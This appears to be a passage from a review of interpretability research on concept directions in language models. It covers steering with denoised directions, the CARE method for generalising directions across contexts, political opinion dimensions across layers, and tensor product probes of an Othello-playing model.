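They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards six concepts and measured success as the percentage of 50 answers that showed the desired behaviour, minus the percentage without steering. Denoising raised this success rate for every concept. The gains ranged from 2 points for corrigibility (28 to 30%) to 16 points for political speech (20 to 36%) with the difference of means, and from 4 to 14 points with linear probes. Each answer counts for 2 points, so some of these gains come from only one or two answers. Relevance to the topic stayed about the same on average but fell in some cases, such as political speech with the difference of means, where it went from 6.05 to 5.44 out of 10.

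The method can reduce random noise, but it cannot separate the concept from other features that correlate with it in the data. If most of the positive texts are also formal, a feature for formality will distinguish the two groups well and may be among the k selected features. The method would then strengthen formality in the direction along with the concept. Zhao and colleagues found that steering became more effective, but they did not measure side effects on other concepts, so their results do not show that the method separates concepts better.

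### Training a direction to work in several contexts

A method called CARE, short for Context-Aided Representation Extraction, deals with nuisances directly, but needs labels for them. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, divide the training texts into environments, such as simple sentences and sentences with a relative clause. They train a shared direction w₀ together with a perpendicular correction w_z for each environment z. The predicted probability of the concept is

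σ(w₀ · h + w_z · h + constant),

where σ converts the score to a probability. The shared direction can also be used alone, when the environment is unknown.

To test this, they trained every method on data in which the environment predicted the concept 95% of the time. They then removed or reversed this correlation. The table gives the percentage of examples classified correctly for two concepts: whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and whether a request is harmful. For harmful requests, the environment was whether the prompt was direct or used a device such as role-play.

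| Concept and model | Correlation in the test | Difference of means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, Gemma-2B | Same as in training | 93.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| | None | 50.0 | 51.2 | 82.0 |
| | Reversed | 6.0 | 9.2 | 68.5 |
| Harmful request, Gemma-2B | Same as in training | 94.7 | 94.5 | 91.0 |
| | None | 69.3 | 70.8 | 86.8 |
| | Reversed | 44.0 | 46.5 | 81.5 |
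| Harmful request, Qwen2.5-7B (layer 15) | Same as in training | 94.0 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| | Reversed | 22.7 | 37.2 | 51.5 |

A classifier that detected only the relative clause would score about 95, 50 and 5% in the three tests. The difference of means for singular and plural had almost exactly these scores, so its readings depended on the sentence's structure and hardly at all on number. CARE did much better with the same activations and training examples. Gemma's activations therefore separated number from structure well enough for number to be read, and most of the mixing came from the method. The evidence for Qwen is inconclusive, because even CARE scored close to chance when the correlation was reversed.

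CARE was the most accurate method in 28 of 30 settings, but its advantage in steering was smaller. Karlekar and colleagues measured how much steering made the model prefer the opposite continuation, such as "are" instead of "is". By this measure, the difference of means was best in 11 of the 30 settings. In one layer of GPT-2, it classified only 6% of the examples correctly under the reversed correlation but was still the best at changing the verb. A direction that mixes number and sentence structure can contain enough of the number direction to steer well, even when structure mostly determines its accuracy.

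The corrections for each environment often improved steering, but for singular and plural in Gemma they reduced the accuracy under the reversed correlation from 68.5% to 12.8%. On 400 prompts from another safety dataset, the shared direction classified 79.7% correctly in Gemma, compared with 66.5% for the best method other than CARE. All the methods learned from the same skewed data, so the results do not show whether CARE is better than balancing the texts.

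The corrections could also help detect when a model represents one concept differently in different contexts, which is distinct from both a blend and ordinary overlap. Karlekar and colleagues built artificial data in which they knew whether a concept's direction varied between environments, then gave each example the correction for the wrong environment. This swap barely changed the accuracy when the direction was the same everywhere, but lowered it sharply when the direction depended on the environment. On real activations, a large drop in accuracy would suggest that no single direction captures the concept.

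### Political concepts that separate in later layers

The degree of mixing sometimes depends on where in the model one looks. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided left and right into economic, diplomatic, civil and social dimensions. A single left–right axis would combine views that don't always go together. They give the example of France's National Front, which is usually placed on the far right but supports left-leaning economic policies.

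Researchers computed directions in Llama-3-8B from pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. At layer 8, the directions for a left-leaning concept and a right-leaning concept had a correlation of 0.85, though they should have differed. At layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. The paper's text identifies the two concepts as economic equality and civil authority, but the accompanying figure shows a different set of concepts.

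Hu and colleagues used the same method at both layers, so the change must come from the activations, although they credit the method with separating the concepts. That doesn't prove that the model mixes equality with authority at layer 8, because the directions came from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using the labels. In early layers, left-leaning and right-leaning statements had almost the same representations, so the greatest variation may have reflected something else that both sets shared. Computing the layer 8 directions from labelled, balanced statements would help show whether the correlation of 0.85 comes from the model or the method.

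Probes trained separately on each dimension stayed accurate on new questions from political quizzes, while a probe trained on a single left–right axis became less accurate. This suggests that the single axis was a blend created by labels that combined four distinctions into one.

### Directions built from shared parts

Directions can also overlap in the model even when it hasn't failed to separate the concepts. Two directions may overlap because their concepts share a part, as "a black piece on D4" and "a black piece on D5" do. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studied this in the Othello model described at the beginning. The board has 64 squares, and each can be empty or hold a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent, so ordinary linear probes need 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions to read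 the board.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg trained a probe that builds these directions from two kinds of parts. It learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of the three states, which they call colours. It also learns a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for a given colour on a given square is

rᵀBf.

Each combination corresponds to the tensor product r ⊗ f, a table of every entry of r multiplied by every entry of f. The dot product of two combinations is

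(r ⊗ f) · (r′ ⊗ f′) = (r · r′)(f · f′).

If all the vectors have length 1 and the vectors for two neighbouring squares have a cosine of 0.5, then the combinations of each square with the same colour also have a cosine of 0.5. The probe's linear map back into activation space can change the angles, but the directions still share their parts.

This probe read the board with 99% accuracy, the same as the ordinary probes, with only 58% as many parameters. The directions calculated from its parts were close to those of separately trained linear probes. Ordinary compression of the 192 directions to the same number of parameters reached only 85% accuracy, so the probe's accuracy comes from the structure of squares and colours and not just from the directions being compressible.

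High accuracy alone does not show that the model uses this structure. In a control, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg gave each of the 192 combinations an unrelated random vector and represented a board as the sum of the vectors for its 64 squares. The same kind of probe reached 99% accuracy. The arrangement of the square vectors that the probe learned is better evidence. For the Othello model, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in vector space were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between squares, counted in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variance in the cosines between their vectors, compared with 24% in the control.

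The squares could also be changed separately, even though their directions share parts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg altered the state of one or more squares in the activations and checked whether the model predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It made almost no errors, whether they used the new probe or the ordinary linear directions. They chose the best steering strength for each position, which makes the result look somewhat better than a fixed strength would.

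They do not claim that the model itself computes tensor products or has separate spaces for squares and colours. The approach requires knowing in advance which parts to look for, which is easier for a board game than for ordinary language.

The restaurant reviews might have a similar structure. Praise for the food and praise for the service share an opinion but apply it to different things, which could explain why their directions overlap so heavily. One could test this by learning separate parts for the opinion and its subject from reviews that don't praise the service. If those parts predicted the missing direction, the overlap would probably come from composition. Erasing the shared part would then remove the opinion itself instead of separating food from service. Removing the overlap between personality traits similarly made steering them less effective in one of the earlier studies.
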